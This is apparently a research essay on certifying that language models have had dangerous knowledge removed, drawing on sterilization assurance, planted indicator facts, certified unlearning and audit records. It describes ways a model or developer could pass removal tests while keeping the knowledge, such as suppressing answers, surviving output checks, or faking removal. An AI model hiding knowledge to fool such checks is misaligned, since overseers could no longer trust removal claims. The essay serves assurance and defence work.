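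Wang and colleagues report that seeding works for both retraining and approximate unlearning. It verifies that a trace tied to a particular person's images has disappeared from the outputs, assuming the company trains honestly but might fake the removal. A developer instead needs to show that nobody can recover a subject from the weights. Because the check relies on outputs, a model that suppresses the seed might pass it.

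The idea is still useful because it resembles putting spores on the product itself instead of on a paper strip. A developer could add an invented detail to real documents in the forget domain, so that the model learns the detail alongside the knowledge it stands for. Removal could still erase the detail and leave the rest of the documents' content, so the developer would need to compare how strongly each resists removal.

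### Harmlessness and the hardest spot

Invented facts are harmless to read, but adding them can damage the model. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on new people caused its knowledge of previously learned people to collapse within a few hundred steps. Mixing in some of the earlier material only partly reduced the damage. Planting invented facts during the original training seems safer. Wei and colleagues inserted 818,000 passages, 0.08% of the tokens in their smaller corpus, and found no loss of general ability.

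That timing means the developer has to prepare the test before training starts. Any planted facts that survive removal also stay in the released model and may reach users as false statements. Spores don't pose this problem because a technician takes the indicators out of the sterilizer before anyone uses the product.

A model has no obvious equivalent of the far end of a tube, and the hardest knowledge to remove depends on the removal method. For a filter, it is probably a sentence about the forget domain inside a document that the developer wants to keep. For unlearning, it may be a fact that appeared often, late in training, or in wording unlike the forget data. Lorcheim and colleagues ran a weak cycle to find which spores were hardest to kill. A developer could similarly plant facts in several positions and run a weak removal first to see which are hardest to remove.

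### A controlled test with a retrained reference

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) continued training nine small open models, of up to 1.7 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text mixed with eight invented facts, four to forget and four to keep. The reference model received the same training without the four facts to forget. Because the other four facts must be kept, an unlearning method can't succeed just by restoring the weights from before this training.

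They repeated this with five random seeds per model, for 45 cases in total, and used several methods to produce 820 unlearned models. Researchers often judge an unlearned model by how closely it matches the reference on the wordings used in training. Yang and Yeung found that models that passed this test still knew the facts in other wordings. Their loss on new paraphrases was 2.82 nats lower than for facts they had never learned, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times higher. *The Unseen Threat* found something similar in image classifiers, where over 7% of the forgotten photographs showed residual knowledge after tiny alterations.

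The reference model also failed a test that any clean model should pass. Yang and Yeung first set fixed limits on how much of the knowledge it was meant to keep an unlearned model could lose, and on how far it could drift when it relearned the forgotten facts. The reference met all the requirements in only 1 of 45 cases, which makes the test as useless as a sterility test that rejects nearly every sterile vial. Even the untreated model, which had learned the facts to keep, failed the limit on those facts in 41 cases.

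Retraining isn't perfectly repeatable either. When Yang and Yeung rebuilt the reference model three times, its loss on a given fact typically shifted by up to 0.93 nats, and by up to 2.92 nats in the noisiest family of models. These shifts equal 0.4 and 1.3 base-ten logs of probability, so chance alone can move the zero point by more than one log.

### Certifying without the reference

Yang and Yeung also built a screen that works without the reference. It compares the four forget facts with invented facts of the same type that no model was trained on. For each fact, it measures how much the candidate's loss differs from the base model's. If these differences rank significantly lower for the forget facts than for the invented ones, the candidate still contains the forget facts.

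The number of unseen facts limits what the screen can detect. With *m* forget facts and *n* unseen ones, the strongest possible result is that all the forget facts rank lowest, and the probability of this by chance is

*p* = 1 / C(*m* + *n*, *m*)

where C counts the ways to choose *m* items from *m* + *n*. With four of each, *p* is 1/70. Testing 20 candidates at once requires 1/400, so the screen could not reject even a completely untreated model. With 16 unseen facts, *p* falls to 1/4,845, and the screen rejected 498 of the 820 candidates. Unseen facts are cheap because nobody has to train on them.

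On a sealed set of questions, the screen rejected the untreated model in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44. But passing the screen is weak evidence of removal, because only 28% of the 322 candidates that passed matched the never-learned level to within typical retraining noise.

Yang and Yeung also built a model that kept all its knowledge but subtracted a fixed penalty from the scores of the forbidden answers. It passed the screen in 28 cases, and still passed in 12 when checks against the reference were added. A relearning test would have exposed it at once because the knowledge was intact.

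Replacing the fixed limits with ones based on the reference and its retraining noise let 38 candidates pass, in 15 of the 45 cases. Of these, 29 came from the family with the noisiest retraining, and only 4 passed under the strictest tolerance. The procedure returns "uncertified" for the other 30 cases. This version of the procedure needs the reference, which a developer of a large model is unlikely to have. The study also used only four forget facts per case, so it can't support a claim of several logs.

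### Knowledge that a model can rebuild

Planted facts work as their own reference only if the rest of the training text gives no clue to them. Yang and Yeung showed this with TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. The official reference model was not trained on the authors to be forgotten, but its loss on questions about them was only about 0.5 to 2 nats, compared with about 8 for matching new questions. It could largely infer the answers from the style of the authors it was trained on. The screen therefore rejected every unlearned model, because none could reach the loss seen on the new questions.

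They prove a general version of this limit. Two models could have the same scores on every available test, even though the forgotten fact is isolated in one and implied by the retained text in the other. The right amount of forgetting differs between the two, but a tester who sees only the scores must give both the same verdict. Under their assumptions, a tester without the reference can choose reliably only if the tester can work out the reference's score from the information available.

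A developer can estimate whether a fact can be inferred from the retained evidence by putting that evidence in the base model's prompt and measuring how well the model then predicts the fact. In 25 test runs, this estimate ranked the cases almost exactly as the true reference did, with a correlation of 0.97. The developer must know which evidence matters, which is easy for planted facts but much harder for a real subject.

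Unlike a dead spore, a removed fact can come back, often by more than one route. Suppose three separate chains of permitted facts lead to a removed fact, and the model can follow each chain one time in five. The chance that at least one chain works is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, even if the fact has left no trace in the weights. A model never trained on the fact would have the same 49% chance, so the removal is perfect by that comparison, but the danger remains. Reducing it would mean removing some of the permitted facts too.

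Indirect questions can also expose knowledge that removal only hid. Qian and colleagues found that attacks often recovered more answers to multi-step questions than to direct ones. For example, after gradient ascent was used to remove knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B, sampling many answers instead of taking the most likely one recovered answers to 42% of direct questions and 56% of multi-step ones. Only a comparison with a model never trained on that knowledge can show whether a correct answer comes from leftover knowledge or was inferred from other facts.

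### A hypothetical indicator set

This design is hypothetical and untested. It assumes a model of about 8 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. Each planted fact gives an invented microbial strain a six-digit catalogue number, so a random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Every passage is worded differently and reads like ordinary text from the forget domain.

| Group | Facts | Passages per fact | What it tests |
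|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | 3,600 | 0 | Guessing, and the never-learned level |
| Rare | 3,600 | 16 | Details from a few sources |
| Common | 3,600 | 64 | How resistance rises with repetition |
| Frequent | 3,600 | 256 | The same, at the highest level in *Hubble* |
| Pervasive | 360 | 4,096 | Knowledge spread over thousands of documents |
| Embedded | 3,600 | 256 | Passages inside documents that the developer keeps |
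| Inferable | 360 | 256 | Facts that other, retained text implies |

This takes about 3.7 million passages. At the average length in *Hubble*, about 98 tokens, they total 360 million tokens, or 0.07% of the training text. That is slightly less than the share that Wei and colleagues planted without harm. In a larger corpus, the developer would need proportionally more passages, because dilution weakens memorization.

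A separate team would keep the list of planted facts so that the people running the removal can't target them. This team would record which facts the model knows before the removal. Afterwards, it would give an attacker a sixth of each group to train on and test whether the rest can be recovered, as Deeb and Roger did with their independent facts. In a large group, no recoveries among 3,000 held-back facts would put the surviving share below 0.1% at 95% confidence, a three-log reduction. If the model had known only 60% of those facts before the removal, the limit would be 0.17%, or 2.8 logs. These figures assume that facts survive independently, which is doubtful when they all have the same format. Some should therefore have dates, places or names as answers, even though these are easier to guess by luck.

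The pervasive group is probably the most important, but it supports the weakest claim because its 300 held-back facts could show at most a two-log reduction. Expanding it to 3,600 facts would take about 1.4 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the training text. That is well below the 3% of repeated data that can significantly degrade models, according to earlier work cited by Wei and colleagues, but it is about four times what Wei and colleagues tested.

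The developer would still have to show that the indicators are hard enough to remove. To do this, it could choose a harmless real subject, such as beekeeping, that is as widely discussed as the forget domain, and remove it with the same method at several reduced strengths. If more of the beekeeping knowledge than of the pervasive group remains after relearning tests, the indicators are too weak and need more passages or more varied ones. The developer would have to repeat the comparison for every removal method, and again after a large increase in model size, since Krishnan and colleagues found that larger models retain more of the knowledge that seems to have been removed.

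## Interpreting a one-in-a-million figure for a single model

Even with suitable indicators and a removal curve that stayed straight, a developer would have to explain what "one in a million" means for a model that exists only once. For syringes, the sterility assurance level (the chance that an item is still contaminated) describes a frequency. A manufacturer that ships 100 million syringes at exactly 10⁻⁶ will ship about 100 contaminated ones. Microbes survive on each syringe independently, so the total will rarely be far from 100, and each contaminated syringe threatens one patient.

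A developer trains one set of weights and copies it to every server and user, so if a capability survives removal, every copy has it. A one-in-a-million chance of survival therefore means a one-in-a-million chance that every copy has the capability, and otherwise none does.

### The same expected harm, spread differently

If one contaminated syringe in 100 causes an infection, the 100 million syringes cause about one infection. A model with a 10⁻⁶ chance of keeping a dangerous capability also causes one infection on average if keeping it would lead to a million infections. But the syringes cause a small, steady harm, while the model causes either no harm or a disaster, so anyone averse to large losses will consider the model worse.

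Shared failure is safer than separate failure if a single success does all the damage. Suppose 100 of a model's users want the removed knowledge, and each tries once. If copies of the model failed separately, as syringes do, the chance that at least one person succeeded would be about 100 in a million. Because the copies fail together, the chance is one in a million, but all 100 people would then succeed. If damage is instead proportional to the number of successes, the expected damage is the same in both cases.

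In aviation, a design error is present in every aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that regulators therefore set the limit for the whole fleet. Catastrophic failures must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type, which comes to about one per billion flight hours. When a shared fault does appear, the regulator can ground the fleet, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can likewise withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

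### What the probability could range over

The one-in-a-million figure could mean that one fact in a million survives removal. If a model held 10,000 facts from the forget domain and each survived independently at that rate, the chance that at least one survived would be about 1%. Lowering that chance to 10⁻⁶ for the whole model would take ten log reductions, as it would for a syringe with a bioburden of 10,000. This calculation does not hold if facts tend to survive together.

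The probability could also be a frequency over training runs. If the developer repeated the training and removal with many random seeds, one resulting model in a million would still hold the knowledge. This interpretation is the closest match to an SAL, but all the runs share the same documents, labels and code. If the filter misses a type of document, it misses it in every run, so the frequency over seeds leaves out what is probably the main risk.

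On a third reading, the figure describes removal procedures and means that one in a million of the models developers had cleared on similar evidence would turn out to hold the knowledge. This rate would include failures caused by overlooked documents and bad tests. Supporting even a claim of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 cleared models with no failures, and new models differ so much from old ones that pooling their results would be questionable.

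The remaining option is to read the figure as an assessor's degree of belief. Bloomfield and Rushby use this meaning for conventional software. If engineers are 95% confident that their methods work, they estimate a 5% chance that the system contains faults. A belief can apply to a single model, so this is the natural reading for someone deciding whether to release one. But one release can't show whether a belief of one in a million was well founded.

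Very small probabilities can be reasonable. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) repeats the observation that nobody could run a lottery without them. But a lottery operator can calculate the odds because they know exactly how the draw works. Sterilization engineers know their mechanism less well, and nobody has yet established a law for how a language model loses knowledge.

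### Certified unlearning and its δ

One branch of unlearning research does prove statements with tiny probabilities in them. The standard definition, which He, Yang and Chang (2025), in *Beyond Uniform Deletion*, set out, compares two random procedures. One trains on all the data *D* and then applies an unlearning step *U* to remove the documents *D_f*. The other trains from scratch on the remaining data *D_r*. If *A* is the training procedure, the unlearning is (ε, δ)-certified when, for every set *T* of possible models,

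Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *D_f*) ∈ *T*] ≤ e^ε Pr[*A*(*D_r*) ∈ *T*] + δ

Pr[*A*(*D_r*) ∈ *T*] ≤ e^ε Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *D_f*) ∈ *T*] + δ

For example, *T* could be the set of all models that reveal a certain fact under a certain attack. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 10⁻⁶, and retraining would produce such a model 2% of the time. Unlearning may then produce one at most about 2.2% of the time, because e^0.1 is about 1.105 and δ adds only 0.0001 percentage points.

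The probabilities come from the random choices in training and unlearning, including noise that the developer deliberately adds. δ is the extra probability allowed beyond the factor e^ε. Roughly, it is the chance that those random choices produce a model that breaks the limit set by ε. If retraining could never produce a model that reveals the fact, unlearning does so with probability at most δ, which closely resembles an SAL.

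An (ε, δ) unlearning guarantee does not give the probability that a model retains knowledge of a subject, because it covers only the removal of specific documents. A developer that filters documents out before training meets the definition for those documents with ε and δ both zero, but the model can still learn the subject from documents that the filter missed. This still satisfies the definition, because a model retrained without the filtered documents would know the subject too.

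The developer also chooses δ in advance and calculates how much noise will achieve it. An SAL is based on measurements of how a process kills microbes, whereas δ follows from a proof and holds as long as the proof's assumptions do.

The guarantee is weaker for the single model a developer releases. *The Unseen Threat* considers an attacker who searches for slightly altered inputs that separate a particular unlearned model from a retrained one. It puts the probability that such inputs separate them by more than a factor of e^(2ε) at 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)). For ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or twenty times δ.

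These proofs do not cover full language models. In a common method, the developer estimates the retrained weights with a single correction:

*w*′ = *w*\* + (*m*/(*n* − *m*)) *H*⁻¹ *g*

Here *w*\* are the trained weights, *n* is the number of training examples, *m* is the number to remove, and *g* is the slope of the loss on the removed examples. The Hessian *H* describes how the loss on the remaining data curves in every direction. The developer then adds enough noise to hide the error in the estimate.

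The method needs a convex loss, one with a single valley, so that training has one best end point. A language model's loss has many valleys. *H* also has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 8 billion weights it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. *The Unseen Threat* notes that the general frameworks also assume a unique solution or a unique long-run distribution of solutions, which may limit their use on complex models. Adding enough noise to avoid these assumptions could ruin the model.

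Researchers who work with large networks therefore often compare outputs instead, such as accuracy or relearning time. The result is evidence from tests, even when they call it a certificate. Yang and Yeung write that their procedure, which picks the best of a given set of unlearned models, "certifies nothing about an individual model in isolation".

### What a little doubt does to a small probability

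Any probability read off a kill curve is correct only if the curve is right. Ord and colleagues write this as

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

where *X* is the bad outcome and *A* means that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The curve supplies only P(*X* | *A*). Suppose an assessor has 1% doubt that the removal curve stays straight, and thinks that the knowledge has a 10% chance of surviving if it doesn't. The second term is 0.01 × 0.1, or 10⁻³, and no result from the curve can lower it.

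| Doubt about the curve | Chance of survival if the curve is wrong | Figure from the curve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 1% | 10% | 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 1% | 10% | 10⁻¹² | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.1% | 10% | 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Six more log reductions would take the figure on the curve from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² but barely change the total probability that the knowledge remains in the model. Reducing the probability that the curve doesn't apply to the model by a factor of ten would lower that total by nearly the same factor.

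A doubt of 1% is not excessive. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and papers are retracted only for serious and visible errors. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results.

"Probing the Improbable" (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) divides the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. For a removal claim, the theory is the law that equal doses remove equal fractions of the remaining knowledge, and the model includes the choice of indicators and tests. An assessor who was 90% sure of the law, 90% sure that the indicators represented the real knowledge, and 99.9% sure of the arithmetic would have 19% doubt overall. Since measured removal curves cover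 at most about three logs, and some go flat, 19% seems closer to the present state of knowledge than 1%.

Ord and colleagues use the example of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Physicists had put the chance that it would create a form of matter able to consume the Earth at less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Their argument took about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. Five years after the machine started running, two researchers found one. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been around to observe its destruction. The corrected limit was lower, at 10⁻¹² per year. A flaw in the argument therefore doesn't make the feared event likely, so the calculation needs both the chance that the argument is flawed and the chance of the event if it is.

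One objection is that doubt about the estimate shouldn't only raise it, since the true probability could also be lower. Ord and colleagues answer that when an estimate is already tiny, almost any alternative is higher. Even a sceptic who sees a 90% chance that the curve's 10⁻⁶ needs no adjustment, and a 10% chance that the figure should be 10⁻³, ends up with about 10⁻⁴.

A second, independent argument that the knowledge was removed helps more than a longer extrapolation. If each argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000, and the 10⁻³ falls to 10⁻⁵. Filtering followed by unlearning does not provide two independent arguments if the developer checks both with the same questions, because a flaw in the questions would undermine both.

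### How sterilization reduces the doubt

The same calculation applies to a syringe. If there is a 1% chance that the kill curve is wrong, and a 10% chance of contamination if it is, the total is again 10⁻³, a thousand times the 10⁻⁶ limit. Manufacturers can reduce this risk because they make many syringes.

Suppose a manufacturer is 99% sure that its process reaches 10⁻⁶, and in the remaining 1% of cases an unknown share *r* of the syringes is contaminated. If it tests *n* syringes and all are clean, the 1% doubt adds about 0.01 × *r*(1 − *r*)ⁿ to the chance that the next syringe is contaminated. A large *r* would almost certainly have produced a positive test, and a small *r* adds little risk. The worst case is *r* = 1/*n*, which adds about 0.0037/*n*. After 3,700 clean syringes, the doubt adds at most about one in a million. With testing alone, it would take three million clean syringes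 to support the same figure.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe similar reasoning for critical software. After *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* failure-free hours is only about even. Engineers who were already 95% confident that the software had no faults can expect about 10*n* more failure-free hours. This assumes that future conditions resemble past ones, so a new supplier or a new organism on the product resets the manufacturer's count. At AAMI's rate, 3,700 sterility tests would also produce about four false positives, and none would detect organisms that don't grow in the broth.

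Lambert and colleagues, who work in the industry, cite several decades of studies by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that linked no hospital infections to terminally sterilized products. According to CDC's *Guideline for Disinfection and Sterilization in Healthcare Facilities* (2008), documented infections from inadequately sterilized instruments are "exceedingly rare", probably because the processes have wide safety margins.

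Actual lapses support a wide margin. *A case study of a real-time evaluation of the risk of disease* (2014) describes a hospital that had run its instrument containers on the wrong steam cycle. Experiments showed that the risk to patients was essentially zero, and the hospital dropped its plan to notify them. Earlier work had found that 72% of surgical instruments carried ten or fewer organisms, mostly harmless, after machine cleaning.

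This record rules out gross failures but is weak evidence for a rate as low as 10⁻⁶. Suppose hospitals use a billion syringes, one contaminated syringe in 100 causes an infection, and investigators trace a tenth of those infections to the syringe. Finding no such infections would mean the contamination rate was below about 3 × 10⁻⁶. If investigators trace only one infection in 10,000, the limit rises to about 3 × 10⁻³. The lower tracing rate may be nearer the truth, since between 3.5% and 19.1% of patients catch an infection in hospital, depending on the country, and most of these infections have no obvious connection to a syringe.

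Direct comparisons of products are no more informative. Surgeons use sheets of donated skin with the cells removed in breast reconstruction, and manufacturers supply some at an SAL of 10⁻³ and others at 10⁻⁶. *Optimizing Outcomes of Postmastectomy Breast Reconstruction With Acellular Dermal Matrix* (2017) reports a study with infections in 20% of patients who received aseptically processed sheets and 8.5% of those who received sterile ones. Even if every contaminated sheet caused an infection, the aseptic sheets' stated level of one contaminated sheet in a thousand would add only 0.1 percentage points to the infection rate. The gap must therefore come from other differences between the groups, or the aseptic sheets were much more contaminated than stated. *Prosthetic Breast Reconstruction and Red Breast Syndrome* (2019) describes another comparison, in which infection rates were 11.1% and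 7.7% although both products had an SAL of 10⁻³.

### Why use of a model gives less feedback

A developer cannot test 3,700 separately made copies of its model, and a clean record from an earlier model is evidence about a new one only to the extent that the two are alike. Developers also replace models within months or a few years, whereas a manufacturer can run the same steam cycle for decades. Patients with infections usually seek treatment, but a person who extracts dangerous knowledge has a strong reason to hide it.

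Unlike bacteria, people who want removed knowledge choose their methods of attack and learn from earlier failures, so years without a known leak may show only that nobody capable has tried.

The developer can still reduce the doubt by attacking its own model, because the attack may find knowledge that survived when the curve was wrong. The remaining risk from a wrong curve is the chance that the curve is wrong, times the chance that the knowledge then survived, times the chance that the attack misses it. If the first two are 1% and 10%, an attack that misses one time in ten brings the total risk to about 10⁻⁴. If the curve itself gives 10⁻⁶, the developer would need an attack that misses only one time in a thousand to bring the total to about 2 × 10⁻⁶. To establish that miss rate at 95% confidence, the attackers would have to find deliberately hidden knowledge in about 3,000 test models in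 a row.

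## Releasing on process records instead of product tests

Sterilization law requires manufacturers to prove that a process works and then show, for each batch, that they ran it as proven, rather than establish the one-in-a-million level by testing. According to *Certifying medical device quality management systems* in Today's Medical Developments, ISO 13485, the international quality management standard for medical device makers, applies this rule to any manufacturing process whose output the maker cannot check afterwards by monitoring or measurement. The maker must validate such a process by producing documented evidence that it consistently gives the required result.

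This standard became part of the United States device rules on 2 February 2026, when FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) took effect. FDA's inspection programme for device makers states that they must validate their processes and, where appropriate, revalidate them after changes. FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997) already described validation as something a company does before it introduces a new product, or when it changes a process in a way that may affect the product.

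Inspectors can now read manufacturers' internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rule let manufacturers withhold. FDA's question-and-answer document *Quality Management System Regulation* confirms this change and confirms that ISO 13485 certification doesn't exempt a company from inspection.

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires makers to sterilize any device labelled sterile by appropriate, validated methods. Lambert and colleagues report that in practice companies follow the standards EN 556-1 for terminal sterilization and EN 556-2 for aseptic processing. EN 556-1 limits the "theoretical probability" of a living microorganism to 10⁻⁶, so the figure is calculated rather than counted. Under EN 556-2, an aseptic manufacturer specifies the conditions in its production area and keeps records showing that they held throughout.

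The European guide to manufacturing sterile medicines puts the design of the plant and process first, written procedures second and monitoring last, as a check that the other two work. American Pharmaceutical Review, which quotes the guide, also cites Luis Jimenez's analysis of American enforcement data from 2004 to 2025, in which "lack of sterility assurance" was the main cause of sterile drug recalls. A company may therefore have to recall vials even when nobody has found a microbe in them.

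### Parametric release

Parametric release applies this rule to individual batches. The manufacturer releases a batch because its process records are in order, without testing it for sterility.

The manufacturer records different measurements for each sterilization method. For steam, these are mainly temperature, pressure and time. For a gas such as ethylene oxide, Lambert and colleagues list temperature, humidity, gas concentration and exposure time. For radiation, the manufacturer records the absorbed dose, which has to lie between a minimum that achieves the sterility assurance level and a maximum the product can tolerate.

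The readings are useful only if the company knows which batch they belong to, how that batch was made and whether the instruments were accurate. Under an audit guide that FDA shares with regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada and Japan, auditors check that a company can trace sterilization results to each batch. Brazil's rules require batch records to include the components used, the settings of special processes, the test results and the final release. If an instrument is found to be out of calibration, the company must also reassess earlier measurements made with it.

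Annex 17 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice limits parametric release to products sterilized in their final container, and a regulator has to authorize it. A completely new product is unlikely to qualify because the applicant needs a history of satisfactory sterility tests. Once a regulator has approved parametric release for a product, any batch that misses its process limits fails, even if it passes a sterility test.

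A manufacturer has to revalidate its process periodically and after changes. McDonnell and Dauria (2025), in *Regulatory science opportunities for contamination controls and sterility assurance*, write that regulators may count adding an equivalent sterilizer or moving the same process to another site as a minor change. Switching from radiation to gas, or altering the temperature, pressure or dose, may count as major. McDonnell and Dauria say that regulators treat most changes as substantial and want to approve them, a practice the two consider too strict. McDonnell works for Johnson & Johnson, which has an interest in looser rules.

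### The Devonport infusion bottles

The case that did most to move regulators towards process control occurred in early 1972, when patients in the Devonport section of Plymouth General Hospital in England collapsed after receiving intravenous dextrose solution, and several died. An official inquiry under the lawyer Cecil Clothier traced the solution to a load of bottles that the manufacturer had autoclaved the year before. Air trapped in the chamber had kept the bottles at the bottom from getting hot enough. A recording thermometer had shown a problem, but staff thought it was faulty, and the load then passed its sterility test.

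If a third of a load is contaminated, it is unlikely to pass by chance, because 20 bottles chosen at random will all test clean only about once in 3,300 tests. But if the technician takes all 20 from the hot upper shelves, where every bottle is sterile, the load will pass every time. The calculation assumes a random sample, which is hard to arrange in a factory.

The manufacturer had evidence of the fault before the bottles left the factory and released them anyway. Keeping records was not enough, because someone also needed the duty to stop the load when a reading was out of range. That is why it matters that a sterility test cannot overrule a failed parameter today. Under the current audit guide, blaming the thermometer would no longer be an excuse either, since a company that believes an instrument is broken has to ask what else it measured wrongly.

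American device law moved in the same direction in 1976, when Congress gave FDA authority over manufacturing methods. The first rules took effect in December 1978.

### Which records an AI developer could keep

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a similar point in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* about AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. They think most safety cases for advanced AI rely too heavily on tests at the time of release. They contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. They want AI safety cases to cover such decisions too, including whether to change a model's training to limit its knowledge of weapons.

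*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) showed with image classifiers that a provider can pass output tests while its model keeps the data. This is another reason to look beyond outputs when checking removal claims.

A training run fits the idea of a batch record well. FDA's audit guide notes that a batch can be a single device. The table pairs the records a developer could keep with their closest equivalents in sterilization. A fingerprint here is a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file.

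| Record | Closest equivalent | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Source, date and fingerprint of every training document | Raw-material and supplier records | Whether a given document entered training |
| Share of labelled forget-domain documents that the filter catches (its recall) | Biological indicators | How much the filter misses |
| Estimated number of forget-domain tokens left | Bioburden | How much text the model could have learned from |
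| Training log, with data order, code version, settings and interruptions | Temperature and pressure chart | Whether the run used the filtered data and nothing else |
| Link between the log and the released weights | Batch number on the label | Whether the released file came out of that run |

#### Counting what the filter left behind

The most direct way to count leftover text is to read a random sample of the documents that passed the filter. Suppose the training text has 500 billion tokens in 500 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. If reviewers read a sample and find nothing from the forget domain, the limits at 95% confidence are these:

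| Documents read | Share of documents left, at most | Tokens left, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 50 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 5 million |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 500,000 |

In Shilov and colleagues' Spanish experiment, about 7 million leftover tokens were enough to noticeably improve a small model's Spanish. Ruling out that many here would take checking about 214,000 documents. This is a rough guide, since a much larger model trained on technical text may behave differently, but it shows that a few thousand spot checks provide little assurance.

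Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly flag one harmless document in a thousand, they will flag 300 in a sample of 300,000, and a second reader has to check those. Missing a relevant document is worse because nothing prompts a second look. This is most likely when the relevant paragraph is in the middle of a long document about something else.

A developer can get a tighter limit by measuring the filter's recall. It collects labelled forget-domain documents that the filter's builders have never seen and counts how many the filter lets through. If the filter catches all of 30,000 such documents, it probably misses less than 0.01% of forget-domain text. If the forget domain made up 0.1% of the original text, or 500 million tokens, at most 50,000 tokens remain, which is a thousandth of the limit from reading 30,000 random documents.

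But the tighter limit holds only if the labelled documents are as hard to recognise as the ones in the training text, just as the spores on an indicator have to be at least as hard to kill as the microbes on the product. Labelled examples usually come from obvious places, such as specialist journals, so they are probably easier to spot than a forum post that never uses the technical terms. Existing filters also miss a lot of text. The classifier for hazardous biology that Shilov and colleagues cite catches 98%, which would leave about 10 million of the 500 million tokens.

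Aseptic manufacturers have a test that an AI developer could copy. They run a growth medium through the filling line in place of the drug and look for growth in the finished units. According to American Pharmaceutical Review, this gives a contamination rate for the line, not a sterility assurance level. Under the European guide, growth in a single unit counts as a failure. The manufacturer must then investigate, repeat the test, review all records since the last successful one, and decide whether to recall the batches made since then.

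For a language model, the equivalent would be to send the labelled documents through the real data pipeline, mixed in with everything else, and see which ones reach the training set. Testing only the classifier would miss a software fault that let a folder of files skip the filter. The developer has a list of the labelled documents, so it can remove any that get through before it starts training. If some do, it should also re-examine every model it has trained since the last clean run.

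#### Logs, suppliers and the released file

The training log has to cover all the text used to train the model, including text added after filtering. Developers often train models further on examples generated by another AI model. If that other model has knowledge from the forget domain, its examples can reintroduce that knowledge, so they need the same filtering and records.

A developer that buys filtered text from a supplier is still responsible for the filtering. FDA's *Sterilization Process Controls* explains that a company hiring a sterilization contractor remains responsible for the sterility of its devices and has to be able to produce the validation and processing records. The developer would likewise need the supplier's recall tests and document list.

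Proving that the released weights came from the run in the log is harder. A fingerprint shows that the file on a server is the one named in the log, but not that the logged training produced it. Zhou and colleagues mention methods that tie a claim to the training, through retained records, replay or cryptographic proofs. They note that these methods need compatible algorithms, records the provider has kept, or special infrastructure, which most ordinary model services lack.

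In a replay, an auditor starts from a saved intermediate version of the model, repeats part of the training with the recorded data, and compares the result with the next saved version. The two will rarely match exactly, because calculations spread over many chips vary slightly, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance.

Replaying a whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so an auditor would replay a sample. Suppose the log divides training into 1,000 stretches, 50 of which used data missing from the document list. Ten random replays would include at least one of those 50 about 40% of the time. If only one stretch was affected, they would include it 1% of the time, although a single stretch of a 500-billion-token run contains 500 million tokens. As with the sterility test, a small sample is likely to miss a rare problem, and one affected stretch may be enough to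 teach the model the knowledge that was meant to be removed.

Record-keeping can also become a formality. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where a safety case rubber-stamps a decision already made. Device regulators guard against this with inspectors who can visit the factory and ask for the files. Records that only the developer reads provide much less assurance.

### Filtering and unlearning as recorded processes

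Filtering is easier to record than unlearning. It produces a decision about every document before training starts, and anyone with the archive can rerun the classifier to check those decisions. If someone later builds a better classifier, the developer can use it to count what the old one missed, whereas a sterilization engineer can't count the microbes that were on a syringe a hospital has already used.

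This advantage depends on keeping the archive, including the unwanted text. Keeping that text is a problem if it is dangerous, and may be unlawful if it is personal data that somebody has asked the developer to erase. The developer could keep only fingerprints of the removed documents. An auditor could then check whether a known document was among those removed, but nobody could run a new classifier on the removed text.

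An unlearning log records the number of steps, the settings and the text used. A reader can tell from it that the developer carried out the procedure, but not how much knowledge the procedure removed. A steam sterilization record is informative because researchers have measured how fast spores die at 121 °C. Unlearning has no such rate to multiply by the number of steps, and the measured curves often level off as the steps increase. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from relearning tests on the finished model, which are product tests.

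Unlearning does have one practical advantage over filtering. A developer can copy the trained weights and repeat the procedure a hundred times, at full and reduced strength, for much less than the cost of a hundred training runs. FDA describes device validation as two stages, first showing that the design is safe and then showing that manufacturing can reproduce it consistently. A developer could study the reproducibility of unlearning on the real model, but would have to use small models for filtering.

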